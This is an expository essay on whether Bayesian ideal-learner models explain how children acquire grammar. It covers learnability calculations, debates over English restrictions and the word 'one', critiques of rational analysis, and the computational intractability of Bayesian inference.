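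Berwick and colleagues also discuss an algorithm by Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud that learns to form complex questions without any ready-made grammars. If two strings of words can replace each other in one sentence, the algorithm assumes that they can do so everywhere. From "The man died" and "The man who is hungry died", it infers that "the man who is hungry" can replace "the man" in questions too. But by the same reasoning, it infers from "eagles eat" and "eagles eat apples" that "eat apples" can replace "eat", which turns "eagles eat apples" into "\*eagles eat apples apples". A learner that generalises this broadly can get complex questions right fairly easily, but it is hard to do so without also accepting a great deal that English forbids.

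### The price of a restriction

Many restrictions in English are exceptions to otherwise general rules. People say "He's taller than she is" but not "\*He's taller than she's". Hsu and colleagues consider such a restriction worth learning once it has saved more bits in encoding what people say than it takes to state.

Suppose that stating the restriction takes 50 bits, and that the looser grammar gives the forbidden "she's" a probability of one quarter in sentences of this kind. "She is" then has a probability of three quarters, so the looser grammar needs log₂(4/3), or 0.415, bits to encode it. The stricter grammar needs none, because it allows only "she is". It therefore saves 0.415 bits per sentence, and after 121 sentences the total saved exceeds the 50 bits needed to state the restriction. A child who hears 30 such sentences a year will need about four years to hear that many.

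The result is very sensitive to both numbers. The child needs less than five months at 300 sentences a year, but 40 years at three a year. If the looser grammar gives only a tenth of its probability to the forbidden form, the restriction saves 0.152 bits per sentence, so the child needs 329 sentences to learn it, or eleven years at 30 a year.

Hsu and Chater applied this method to fifteen restrictions in English. To estimate how much probability a looser grammar would waste, they looked at similar words without the restriction. For example, people say both "gave the library some books" and "gave some books to the library", but only "donated some books to the library". The more often people choose the first form with "give", the more surprising its absence with "donate", and the sooner a learner should notice the restriction.

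Most of these constructions are too rare in recordings of speech to children to count reliably, so the researchers counted them in a collection of 385 million words of American English, 90% of it written. They assumed that a child hears six million words a year. The restriction on contracting "is" was the easiest to learn, followed by those on "arrive" and "come", which forbid sentences such as "\*He arrived the plane safely". An ideal learner could acquire some of the fifteen within a few years, but others would take longer than a human lifetime. The restriction on "wanna", which rules out "\*Who do you wanna win?", would take 3,800 years.

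Hsu and Chater advise against taking the absolute numbers literally. They assumed that the child's grammar contains 100,000 symbols. If it contained only 200, every estimate would be roughly halved, because each symbol in a restriction would take about 7.6 bits to name instead of 16.6. The 50 bits in the example are enough to name about three symbols in the larger grammar. The estimates also depend on how much speech a child hears, and a child who hears 100,000 words a month would need five times as long as they suggest.

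Even so, children judge sentences with "wanna" much as adults do by the age of four, and no plausible adjustment brings the estimate of 3,800 years down that far. The estimate may be too high partly because it relies on written texts, since "Who do you want to win?" is presumably more common in conversation. But the method also considers each restriction by itself, which Perfors and colleagues warn against. A child might get the restriction from something learned elsewhere in the grammar, or might never form the rule that needs restricting. If neither is true, "wanna" is a much better case for an innate constraint than auxiliary fronting.

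### Do people's judgments follow the estimates?

If people learn these restrictions from the statistics of what they hear, Hsu and Chater reasoned, they should be surer of the ones that are easier to learn. They asked 200 native speakers, mostly Americans, to rate sentences from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (extremely odd). A forbidden sentence can sound odd for unrelated reasons, so each restriction needed a set of four:

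| | Form that the restriction rules out | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted verb | "\*Tom donated the hospital money" | "Tom donated money to the hospital" |
| Similar verb | "Tom gave the hospital money" | "Tom gave money to the hospital" |

The researchers subtracted the difference between the two ratings in the second row from the difference in the first. The result measures how much worse the forbidden form sounds because of the restriction itself. This measure correlated with the estimated ease of learning at 0.67 in one of their two sets of sentences and 0.63 in the other.

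A rival explanation is that people reject "\*donated the hospital money" simply because they have heard "donated" so often in the other form. The correlations with frequency alone were 0.43 and 0.38, neither statistically significant. This favours the calculation in bits, but only weakly, because with just fifteen restrictions a gap of this size between two correlations could easily be due to chance.

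The prediction also goes beyond the model. An ideal learner either has enough evidence to justify a restriction or does not, and the model doesn't represent degrees of certainty. Taken literally, the model implies that none of the participants, the oldest of whom was 96, had lived long enough to learn the restriction on "wanna". The correlations do suggest that people's knowledge of these restrictions reflects the evidence for them, but they are also compatible with an innate bias that experience strengthens.

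### How "one" changed sides

When someone says "Look, a yellow bottle! Do you see another one?", adults usually take "one" to mean a yellow bottle, not just any bottle. Linguists traditionally explain this by proposing that "one" stands for a phrase, which can include an adjective, and never for a bare noun. The usual evidence is that "the student with long hair and the one with short hair" sounds fine, while many people find something wrong with "the student of chemistry and the one of physics", where "one" would have to replace the noun alone.

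C. L. Baker argued in 1978 that children could not learn from what they hear that "one" can stand for a phrase such as "yellow bottle". A second yellow bottle is also a second bottle, so most uses of "one" fit the mistaken idea that it stands only for a noun. In 2003 Jeffrey Lidz, Sandra Waxman and Jennifer Freedman tested 18-month-old infants. The infants saw a yellow bottle while a voice called it "a yellow bottle", and then saw a yellow bottle next to a blue one. They looked longer at the blue bottle, which was new to them, when the voice asked a neutral question, but longer at the yellow bottle when it asked whether they saw "another one". The researchers also found that fewer than 1% of the uses of "one" in speech to children clearly ruled out the mistaken idea, and concluded that the infants could not have learned the correct meaning from what they heard.

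Terry Regier and Susanne Gahl answered in 2004 that the infants could have learned it from what they did not hear. If "one" could mean just "bottle", adults should sometimes mention a yellow bottle and then call a blue one "another one". On that reading, with five equally common colours, the second bottle would be yellow only one time in five. Each yellow second bottle therefore favours the correct analysis by 5 to 1, and three favour it by 125 to 1. This again applies the size principle, but the learner must already know that "yellow bottle" is a phrase and that "one" stands for either a phrase or a noun.

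In 2009 Lisa Pearl and Lidz pointed out that this learner considered only sentences with an adjective. Far more often, people say something like "Look, a bottle! There's another one!" Both analyses fit this example, but the mistaken analysis, in which "one" replaces only single nouns, allows a smaller range of possibilities, so the size principle now favours it. Pearl and Lidz showed that a learner that used all of its evidence reached the wrong analysis, and that it succeeded only if it ignored sentences without an adjective. They argued that a tendency to ignore just these sentences must be specific to language.

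Pearl and Benjamin Mis reported in 2016 that a learner that also used evidence from other pronouns, such as "it", would look at the bottles as the infants did, without having to ignore anything. But what it learned about "one" varied with the context and was not the adult rule, so the infants may not have known that rule either. John Payne, Geoffrey Pullum and colleagues had already argued in 2013 that Baker was wrong about English because speakers do use phrases like "the one of physics", in which case children have no such rule to learn.

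Both rival learners in this dispute used Bayes' rule, but they led to opposite conclusions because their modellers made different choices about what counts as evidence. An ideal learner model does not specify which data a child would use, so the modeller has to decide.

### Building grammars from general parts

All of these Bayesian learners chose among grammars or rules that someone had written for them. In a 2022 study, Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi instead built a learner that considers computer programs made up of a few general operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first symbol of a string, comparing strings and choosing at random. Programs can also call themselves, and together these parts can express any computation. Shorter programs start out more probable, as with Solomonoff's learner, but this learner ran on a real computer, which searched for good programs by randomly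 changing those it already had.

Yang and Piantadosi gave the learner examples from 74 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a mathematical rule. In one, every string consists of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. In another, the same number of *c*s comes after the *b*s, a pattern that no context-free grammar can produce. The learner received only correct strings, and for almost every language it found the right program from a small number of them.

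| Learner | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Perfors and colleagues | Word classes, four types of grammar, hand-written grammars, a preference for short ones, a way of discounting repetition | That English has phrases inside phrases |
| Hsu and Chater | A general rule and its restriction, the cost of each, knowledge of similar words | When the restriction is worth having |
| Regier and Gahl | Phrases, two possible meanings of "one", attention to sentences with adjectives | That "one" can mean "yellow bottle" |
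| Yang and Piantadosi | Operations on strings, programs that call themselves, a preference for short ones | Complete rules for formal languages |

Simple arithmetic shows why so few examples can be enough. One program counts how many tosses of a coin it takes to get heads, then prints that many *a*s and the same number of *b*s. A second program does the same for the *a*s but tosses again to decide the number of *b*s. The first gives "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, while the second gives them 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. Together, the three strings favour the first program by 2 × 4 × 8, or 64 to 1, which is six bits. An average string saves two bits, so about 25 strings would offset the 50 bits needed to state a rule of that length, compared with 121 sentences for the restriction on "she's".

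Every string in an artificial language of this kind follows the rule the learner has to find, and none contains a mistake. By contrast, only a tiny fraction of what children hear bears on the rule for complex questions. Their input also contains slips and thousands of different words, and they have to work out what the sentences mean. Yang and Piantadosi did show that a learner can build rules involving nested structure from parts that aren't specific to language, but they used artificial strings. Perfors and colleagues used real speech but supplied the grammars.

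## When an ideal learner is a good idealisation of a child

Researchers use ideal learners for three purposes. The first is to find the most that anyone could learn from a body of speech. The second is to define the problem a child solves in learning a language, including what would count as solving it well. The third is to predict what people will do, such as which picture a child will point to or how odd an adult will find a sentence. Assuming perfect memory can be harmless for one of these purposes but seriously misleading for another.

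Hsu and Chater use their model for all three. They state the learner's problem as finding the shortest description of what people say, calculate how many sentences would justify each restriction, and check whether the results predict adults' ratings. Different ratings would not have changed the number of sentences needed to justify a restriction.

### What failure proves and success does not

If an ideal learner with a given hypothesis space and prior can't work out the structural rule for questions from the speech children hear, no other learner with the same biases can do so reliably, because forgetting sentences or running out of time adds no information. A child might still guess right. But if Crain and Nakayama's thirty children had each picked the linear or the structural rule at random, the chance of all thirty picking the structural one would have been about one in a billion.

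The biases here have to include everything besides the data that affects the learner's conclusions, including what it overlooks. In the dispute over "one", Pearl and Lidz's learner reached the wrong meaning when it used all its evidence and the right one when it ignored sentences without an adjective. A child who happened to ignore those sentences would do better than the ideal learner. So if children succeed where an ideal learner fails, they must have something it lacked, but this could be a habit of attention rather than knowledge of grammar. Similarly, Hsu and Chater's calculation that the restriction on "wanna" would take 3,800 years to learn applies to children who share their learner's biases and treat the restriction on its own, not to every child without linguistic biases.

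Success tells us less about children. If the ideal learner finds the structural rule, the speech contained enough information for a learner with its biases to do so. But a child might not notice the information, forget it, or never think of the right rule. Clark and Lappin (2013) treat it as uncontroversial that the computational limits on other mental abilities also apply to learning.

It matters how easily the ideal learner succeeds. Each decisive question favours the structural rule over Freidin's permissive grammar by 2 to 1, which is one bit of evidence. A child who heard 750 of these questions and took in only one in ten would still have 75 bits. A child who heard 15 and took them in at the same rate would have one or two bits, little better than a guess. Extra evidence can make up for a lot of inattention, but it can't help a child who never considers the structural rule.

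### Which false assumptions do harm

A physicist can work out how a ball rolls down a slope without friction, then add friction and see how much changes. Perfect memory can be a similar assumption, because a modeller can replace the ideal learner with one that forgets and compare both with people. In *Throwing out the Bayesian baby with the optimal bathwater*, Frank (2013) mentions models of how people pick out words in continuous speech, which match human performance extremely poorly until modellers add severe limits on memory. Comparing the two versions suggests what the ideal one is missing. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yuan Yang and Piantadosi say they expect that researchers could add similar limits to their learner.

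Other assumptions remove what needs explaining. Dupoux points out in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* that most studies of grammar learning assume infants already have error-free, adult-like categories of sounds and words. He doubts that such models solve the problem infants face. A child may need to know something about phrases to work out which words are nouns, and something about nouns to work out the phrases. Perfors and colleagues' learner was given the word classes, so it only had to work out the phrases. Adding a few mistakes to the classes would not make the learner work them out for itself.

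It can be hard to tell which kind of assumption a model makes. Elliot Murphy and Evelina Leivada objected that Yang and Piantadosi's model learns "strings, not structures". In *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, Piantadosi and Yang (2022) answer that the model uses strings to infer the processes that generate them, including some equivalent to context-free grammars. They judge the model by whether it gets the set of strings right, and note that Chomsky himself defined a language as a set of sentences. This answers the charge that the model learns no structure. But two grammars can generate the same strings and group the words differently, so a test on strings alone doesn't test the knowledge of meaning that Berwick and colleagues want explained.

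### Chomsky's own idealisations

Nativists also idealise. Chomsky distinguished *competence*, which is what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, which is how they use it. As Perruchet and Poulin-Charronnat (2015) recount, he set aside "grammatically irrelevant conditions" such as limited memory, distraction and slips. For example, hardly anyone can follow "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died" on first hearing, and nobody would say it in conversation. Linguists still count it as grammatical, because it applies the rule behind "The rat that the cat bit died" twice, and they attribute the difficulty to limited memory.

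Chomsky also treated language acquisition as instantaneous, with the child receiving all the evidence at once and arriving at the adult grammar in a single step, though he knew that this was false. The assumption is harmless if the order of the evidence and the stages in between make little difference to the result. Order makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian learner, because multiplying likelihoods gives the same product in any order. It could make a difference to a child who permanently switched a parameter on first hearing "Can't complain".

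Nativists therefore can't dismiss an ideal learner merely because it has a perfect memory. Their own argument needs such a learner, since the claim that speech is too poor to teach a rule implies that even a learner who missed nothing would fail. But idealising a learner is not quite the same as idealising an adult speaker, because limits on memory may be irrelevant to what an adult knows about grammar and still determine what a child can learn. Similarly, tiredness doesn't affect which pieces a pianist already knows, but she wouldn't have learned any if she had always been too tired to practise.

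### Rational analysis and its critics

Using an ideal learner to explain behaviour needs a further argument. John Anderson supplied one, which he called *rational analysis*, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990). The researcher specifies the goal of a mental process and the environment in which it operates, makes as few assumptions as possible about the mind's limits, and works out the best behaviour. The researcher then compares this with what people do and revises the analysis if they differ. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied the method to memory in 1991. They found that the longer a word had been absent from *New York Times* headlines, the less likely it was to reappear, and that this decline resembled the rate at which people forget. Forgetting therefore looks like a sensible response to the falling chance that a memory will be needed.

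Anderson and Schooler could measure the relevant environment. Endress (2013), in *Bayesian learning and the psychology of rule induction*, objects that Bayesian models of learning generally lack such measurements, and that we don't know what evolution has optimised. For language, recordings of what adults say to children provide part of what is missing, but they don't show how probable a child finds each grammar before hearing any of that speech.

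**Neglect of mechanism.** In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love argue that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without considering how the mind represents and processes information. They compare it to behaviourism, which also did without mechanisms, and to evolutionary psychology, which often assumes that behaviour is optimal. They recommend a "Bayesian Enlightenment" that combines rational and mechanistic explanations. Chater, Goodman and colleagues reply in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that this criticism would be needed if Bayesian fundamentalists existed, but that they do not. They say Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and the brain, and compare rival models rigorously. In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), their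 response to commentators, Jones and Love ask researchers to distinguish mathematical progress from progress in psychological theory.

Whether the complaint is fair depends on what a model is for. In *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik proposes that children have causal models of the world and that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which they learn them. This is a claim about what happens in a child's head, so evidence about mechanisms could refute it. Perfors and colleagues asked only what an ideal learner could conclude from the recordings of Adam, so their result would hold even if children learn differently.

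Bowers and Davis (2012) argue that Bayesian modellers often choose priors and likelihoods to suit data they already have. One of their examples is *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, a 2002 paper that explains several visual illusions by assuming a prior in favour of slow movement. They think other priors and likelihoods would probably fit such data just as well, which would make a successful model "nothing more than a 'just-so story'".

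The example of the two languages of 1,000 and 2,000 sentences shows how easily this can happen. A learner who starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the small language, and assumes strong sampling, gives it a probability of 0.91 after ten sentences. Another learner starts with odds of only 5.6 to 1 against it and treats half the sentences as weakly sampled. For this learner each sentence favours the small language by 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, and the probability after ten sentences is also 0.91. A psychologist who tested people only at that point could not tell which model was right. After five sentences, however, the first learner gives the small language a probability of 0.24 and the second gives it 0.58. Researchers can therefore distinguish models that fit the same result by testing their predictions in conditions that were not used to choose the assumptions.

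Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) answered Bowers and Davis's criticism in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They say that Bowers and Davis misdescribe why researchers build these models and how they use them, and do not compare the approach with specific alternatives. They also dispute that Bayesian models are more flexible than others. Bowers and Davis respond that researchers can't infer people's priors from a good fit, even if they make no claim of optimality and want only to explain what a process is for. Bowers and Davis are right about any single good fit, but flexibility is a weaker objection to a model if researchers have fixed its assumptions in advance or measured them separately.

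In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis write that researchers also choose which tasks to report and which probabilistic model to apply. The rival learners in the dispute over "one" illustrate the choice of model. Perfors and colleagues faced a similar choice about whether to count repeated sentences, but they reported the results both ways, so readers can see how much the choice affects the results.

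**What a match with the data confirms.** Suppose a hundred people have each heard the ten sentences and give the small language a probability of 0.91. If they want to be right when asked to name the language, all hundred should name the small one, because it is likelier. In many experiments, though, groups divide their answers in proportion to the probabilities, so about 91 people would name the small language and nine the large one. Researchers have taken this match between answers and probabilities as confirmation that people are Bayesian. But if the probabilities are accurate, a person who chooses answers in these proportions is right only about 84% of the time, compared with 91% for someone who always gives the likelier answer. Eberhardt and Danks conclude in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences* that the usual way of confirming these models relies on premises that contradict the claim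 that people are Bayesian.

A Bayesian can explain the match in other ways. People might have different priors, so that each gives the answer they find more likely and 91 happen to agree. Or each person might save effort by considering only one or two guesses, drawn at random in proportion to their probability. Testing the same people repeatedly would help to decide, since their answers should vary more if they are drawing guesses at random. The problem matters less when the evidence is overwhelming. After twenty sentences, the large language has a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so nearly everyone should name the small one under either explanation.

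**Bayesian models without optimality.** *Bayesian models of cognition revisited* (Tauber, Navarro and colleagues, 2017) separates models that set a standard for correct inference from descriptive models, which only express a psychological theory in terms of probabilities. With a descriptive model, researchers can estimate people's priors from their answers without having to claim that these priors are right for the environment. Navarro, Dry and Lee's work on strong and weak sampling can be read as descriptive, because it estimates how people treat examples and does not set a standard for how they should.

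Treating the model as descriptive avoids many of the objections, but the model then no longer explains why people reason as they do, and it has to compete with non-Bayesian descriptions on equal terms. It also can't set an upper limit on what can be learned from speech. In a philosophical critique focused on rational analysis, Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) likewise conclude tentatively that a suitably modified Bayesian cognitive science is defensible.

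### Repeated syllables and monkey calls

These disputes are easier to settle with simple rules than with a whole grammar. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could learn patterns such as ABB, in which the last syllable repeats ("ba-li-li"). *Three ideal observer models for rule learning in simple languages* (Frank and Tenenbaum, 2011) explained this and several later experiments with the size principle. An infant who has heard "pu-li-li" and "ba-pu-pu" knows three syllables, which can form 27 triplets, six of which follow ABB. Each ABB triplet is therefore 4.5 times as probable under the ABB rule as under a rule that allows any triplet, so hearing three of them favours ABB by 91 to 1.

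Endress tested whether adults prefer the narrower rule. Fourteen people heard 16 triplets of spoken syllables, all ABB or all AAB. They then chose which of two new triplets was like the ones they had heard. One consisted of new syllables in the wrong pattern and the other of rhesus monkey calls in the right pattern. "Made of syllables" is a broader rule than ABB, so Endress expected the model to favour the monkey calls, but participants chose them only 24% of the time. People could recognise the pattern in monkey calls, since another fourteen who chose between two triplets of monkey calls picked the right pattern 75% of the time. Endress concluded that people learn whichever rule is most salient.

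Frank replied that the experiment shows only that size is not the sole influence, and that a probabilistic model can combine size with salience. He also cited other evidence for the size principle, including the experiment in which children learned the word "fep". Endress had already granted that the result can't exclude a role for size. The result is also hard to interpret because the narrowest rule for what participants heard is "ABB and made of syllables". Someone who had learned that rule would have had to reject both options, so the choice may show which violation people find worse rather than which rule they learned. Still, the size principle alone did not predict the participants' choices.

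Another test used piano tones. Endress and colleagues had earlier found that adults easily learned patterns with repeated tones but remained near chance on patterns such as "lowest, highest, middle", even after hundreds of trials with feedback. Frank and Tenenbaum attributed the difficulty to the many rules that fit the harder patterns. Endress objected that just as many rules fit a rising melody, so by that account people should find it equally hard to tell rising melodies from falling ones, but fourteen people did so correctly 89% of the time.

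Frank then ran the model on these melodies and found that it distinguished them easily, because a falling melody breaks nearly every rule that a rising one obeys, so Endress had derived the wrong prediction. Endress (2014) responded in *How are Bayesian models really used?* with new simulations in which the model did about 20% better on repeated tones than on rising and falling ones, even though most people made almost no mistakes on the rising and falling ones. The exchange at least shows that it is useful to have a model precise enough for its critics to run.

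The forgetting rates are harder to defend. Frank and Tenenbaum's simplest model had no adjustable parameters and always learned the correct rule, so it couldn't predict when people would do badly. They then added a probability that the learner misremembers what it hears. Endress found that they set this forgetting rate to 10% in some simulations and to 40%, 60% or 80% in others.

One experiment they modelled was Rebecca Gómez's, in which adults heard triplets of nonsense words whose first word predicted the third. The middle word came from a set of 2, 6, 12 or 24 words, and people did well only with 24. The model reproduced this with a forgetting rate of 60%. But to keep the sessions equally long, Gómez had played each triplet 72 times when the set had two words and only six times when it had 24. People presumably remember triplets better when they hear them more often. When Endress estimated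 the model's performance with forgetting rates that rose from 10% for the smallest set to 60% for the largest, it did best with two words, whereas people had done best with 24.

Frank defends adjustable numbers by arguing that the experiments differed in participants' age, materials and amount of exposure, and that no theory of memory covers them all. He adds that the numbers could not make the model fit just any result. He concedes that the model counts each distinct triplet in Gómez's experiment once, however often people hear it, and calls this a major simplification. The decision whether to count repetitions also determined whether Perfors and colleagues' learner preferred phrases.

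Endress also thinks that no infant could do the calculations. In an experiment that paired syllables with shapes, infants would have had to check about 900 imaginary triplets a second to know how narrow each rule was. Frank answers that people can judge numbers without counting. Endress replies that they do this with dots they can see, not triplets they have never heard. But if the model only states which inference would be correct, infants don't have to count triplets, and the objection fails. A forgetting rate, however, describes a limit on real learners. Once the model's success depends on such rates, Frank and Tenenbaum can no longer answer every doubt about mechanisms by saying that they are describing the problem learners face and not the steps learners take to solve it.

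Vision researchers use ideal observers more strictly, as a baseline for measuring people. Frank notes that they have found people efficient at telling wavelengths of light apart, for instance, but clearly below the ideal in sensitivity to contrast. He says that he and Tenenbaum did not claim that learners are optimal either. Endress complains that when people fell short of the model, Frank and Tenenbaum added assumptions until it fitted, instead of reporting the shortfall as a finding.

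Endress's own explanation assumes that people can detect repetitions, remember what comes at the edges of a sequence, and expect new items to fit every pattern they have picked up. Frank calls this circular because it doesn't specify which patterns those are. Endress replies that experiments can identify them. Both accounts need a list of the patterns people can notice. Frank and Tenenbaum state theirs in advance and derive numerical predictions from it. Endress relies on independently supported mechanisms but can't explain Gómez's results either.

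### Speech is not a sample drawn from a grammar

The sentences a child hears are not a random sample from a grammar, because adults have limited memories, lose track of what they are saying, and talk about what matters to them at the time. In *Acquiring a language vs. inducing a grammar* (2024), Dupre uses this to object to the many models in which a grammar produces the sentences a learner hears, so that the learner can work backwards from the sentences to the grammar.

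The objection is most serious for indirect negative evidence. A learner who never hears "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", or anything like it, would conclude that English forbids such sentences, which most linguists consider a mistake. People also don't ask "\*Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", and a learner who concluded that English forbids it would be right, although people would rarely have a reason to ask it. The child's evidence is the same in both cases, because she hears neither kind of sentence.

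If speakers would use a form once in a thousand utterances when it is allowed, its absence from 6,900 utterances favours a ban by about 1,000 to 1. If they would use it only once in a million, a child who hears 1.5 million utterances by the age of five without encountering it has odds of only about 4.5 to 1 in favour of a ban. A learner who does not know how often speakers would want to use a form, or how hard they would find it to use, can't tell which calculation applies.

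One way to avoid this problem is to assume weak sampling, which in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* means sorting sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones without assuming anything about how speakers produce them. A learner that does this will not mistake a lapse of memory for a rule of grammar, but it cannot use indirect negative evidence.

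Chater and Vitányi's theorem still holds despite the objection, because it allows any computational process to produce the speech, including one affected by poor memory and by what the speaker wants to say. But the theorem shows only that the learner will predict speech well, not that it will separate the grammar from everything else that affects speech. Two programs could make the same predictions about everything a child hears, even if one contains a grammar that forbids the sentence about the rat and the other contains a grammar that allows it but a memory too limited to handle it.

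A defender of rational models can do better by having the learner compare different ways of saying the same thing. Someone who says "He's taller than she is" could have expressed the same thought with "she's" if English allowed it, so a lack of interest in the topic can't explain why nobody does. Hsu and Chater's calculations use comparisons of this kind. Such comparisons help less with islands, because people seldom want to ask the questions that islands rule out, however they are worded.

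The defender can also include the speaker's limits in the model:

P(sentence) = Σ P(message) × P(sentence | message, grammar, memory)

The sum covers all the messages a speaker might want to convey. Perfors and colleagues took a small step in this direction by allowing for speakers who reuse old sentences. A child could learn something about likely messages from the situation, and something about memory from its own trouble with long sentences. But separating the effects of memory from those of grammar also takes evidence. Linguists attribute the difficulty of the sentence about the rat to memory partly because adults can work it out with time and a pencil, and a four-year-old is unlikely to do this.

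Nativists face the same problem when a child has to set parameters from speech that includes "Can't complain". Knowing that people forget things, get distracted and talk about what interests them is knowledge about people rather than grammar, so a defender of ideal learners can build it into the learner without conceding that children have a linguistic bias. The learner then has more to infer, though, from the same few million sentences.

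## Learning within limits of time and memory

A child has only a few years to learn a grammar, and Bayes' rule takes a lot of computing. It divides by a sum over every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses grows quickly as grammars become richer. Suppose each rule of a grammar joins two phrases to make a larger one, as a noun phrase and a verb phrase make a sentence. With three kinds of phrase, there are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, possible rules. A grammar can include or leave out each rule, so there are 2^27, or about 134 million, possible grammars.

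| Kinds of phrase | Possible rules | Possible grammars | Time to score them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 256 | Less than a microsecond |
| 3 | 27 | 134 million | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 5 | 125 | 4.3 × 10^37 | 1.3 × 10^21 years |

A learner can cope with a huge number of hypotheses if there is a shortcut. Someone looking up one name among a million in a phone book needs only about 20 steps, because alphabetical order lets her discard half the remaining names each time. For many problems, though, there is probably no shortcut that always works. Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Quick" here means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking a school timetable for clashes is quick, but making one without clashes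 can take a very long time. A quick method for solving any one NP-hard problem would give quick methods for solving every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

### Grammars that a learner can find

Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, argue that computation is a much greater obstacle to learning a language than lack of data. Randomly drawn sentences usually contain enough information to identify the grammar, but the learner still has to find it. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that, if certain codes are secure, no efficient method can learn a class of simple machines that produce only finite languages, even if a teacher labels every example as grammatical or ungrammatical. Such correction makes almost every language learnable in Gold's setting, which puts no limit on the learner's time,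 but it does not ensure that a language can be learned efficiently.

Children nevertheless learn much richer languages. A proof of hardness doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that every method is slow on some cases, and the languages children meet may not be among them. One well-known NP-hard puzzle is to label many statements true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions. It is usually hard only when the number of conditions is intermediate. If there are few, many labellings work, and if there are very many, it soon becomes clear that none does.

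How a learner represents grammars partly determines which cases are easy. A finite-state machine reads a sentence word by word and moves between a fixed number of states. In a *deterministic* machine, each word leads from a given state to at most one other state, while in a *nondeterministic* machine it may lead to several. Both types can describe exactly the same languages. But a learner that can ask a teacher whether particular sentences are grammatical can learn deterministic machines efficiently, while no efficient method is known for nondeterministic ones.

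Clark and Lappin attribute this difference to what the states stand for. In the smallest deterministic machine for a language, two beginnings of a sentence, such as "the bird" and "the child" might be, lead to the same state exactly when speakers can continue them in the same ways. A learner can look for evidence of this in the sentences. Clark and Lappin call a grammar *objective* if its basic parts correspond to observable patterns of this kind. They argue that children's grammars must be objective because nearly all known efficient learning methods produce such grammars.

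The Clark and Eyraud algorithm that Berwick and colleagues criticised is one of these methods. Suppose its only input is "The bird sings", "The child sings" and "The small bird sings".

1. The learner lists every string of neighbouring words, along with the words on either side. "Bird", "child" and "small bird" all occur between "the" and "sings".
2. It puts strings that share a context into one class. Call this class N.
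3. It writes rules that build longer strings from shorter ones. "Small bird" belongs to N and consists of "small" followed by a member of N, so the learner concludes that "small" followed by any member of N is also in N.

The learner now accepts "The small child sings", which it has never heard, and "The small small bird sings", with any number of "small"s. It has found a rule about phrases without already knowing what a noun is. It also works fast. A five-word sentence contains 15 strings of neighbouring words, so 1,000 such sentences contain at most 15,000 strings, or about 112 million pairs to compare. Doubling the number of sentences roughly quadruples the number of pairs. By contrast, going from three kinds of phrase to four multiplies the number of grammars in the table by more than 100 billion.

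The method is too crude for English. If the learner puts strings in the same class whenever they share one context, it makes errors like "\*eagles eat apples apples". If it requires them to share every context, nearly every word gets its own class, because hardly any two words behave exactly alike. Clark and Lappin describe later versions with overlapping classes. They also describe Ryo Yoshinaka's extension to grammars closer to those linguists use, but call the range it can learn extremely limited.

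The learner also treats "the small" as a unit, because "the" and "the small" both occur before "bird sings". This doesn't affect which sentences the learner accepts, but it matters for meaning, since "small" describes the bird. Clark and Lappin accept that learning the right groupings is a harder task and say that work on it has only begun.

They also think their argument counts against principles and parameters, because many parameter settings are remote from anything a child can observe. Limiting the child to a finite number of grammars does not solve the problem. Researchers have constructed sets of 2^n grammars, defined by n yes/no choices, that nobody could learn efficiently unless they could also break a cryptographic code. Thirty such choices give about 1.07 billion grammars, and a child who tried a different one with each utterance would get through about 0.14% of them in 1.5 million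 utterances.

A nativist can reply that children set each parameter separately, using a recognisable type of sentence such as "tengo hambre". Thirty parameters would then take only 30 decisions. But this reply works only for parameters that have their own recognisable evidence, and Clark and Lappin already demand something close to this of a grammar.

Limits on time can also restrict which languages a learner acquires without restricting which ones it can consider. Clark and Lappin imagine a learner that only memorises sentences. After 1,000 examples it cannot have learned a language of a million sentences, yet nothing in its design excludes large languages. Similarly, a Bayesian learner with a prior over all context-free grammars will find only some of them if it must stop after a fixed time. Charles Yang wrote in 2008 that learning is impossible "unless the hypothesis space is tightly constrained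 by prior knowledge". Clark and Lappin reply that a narrow range of learnable languages doesn't imply a narrow hypothesis space.

They are right about this, but the way a learner searches is also an inductive bias, and it could be inborn or even specific to language. Their argument shows only that such a bias doesn't have to be a list of permitted grammars.

### When an approximate answer is just as hard

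Bayesian modellers usually answer worries about computing time by saying that the mind only approximates the correct inference. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, argue that this is not enough. Their example is the *most probable explanation*, a calculation that many Bayesian models use. The learner has some observations, a set of hypotheses that may each be true or false, and a network showing how these affect one another's probability. It has to find the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most probable given the observations.

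This problem is NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to find a combination that is nearly as probable as the best one, or one whose probability reaches any chosen level between 0 and 1. Approximating probabilities in these networks by sampling is also intractable in general, as Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*.

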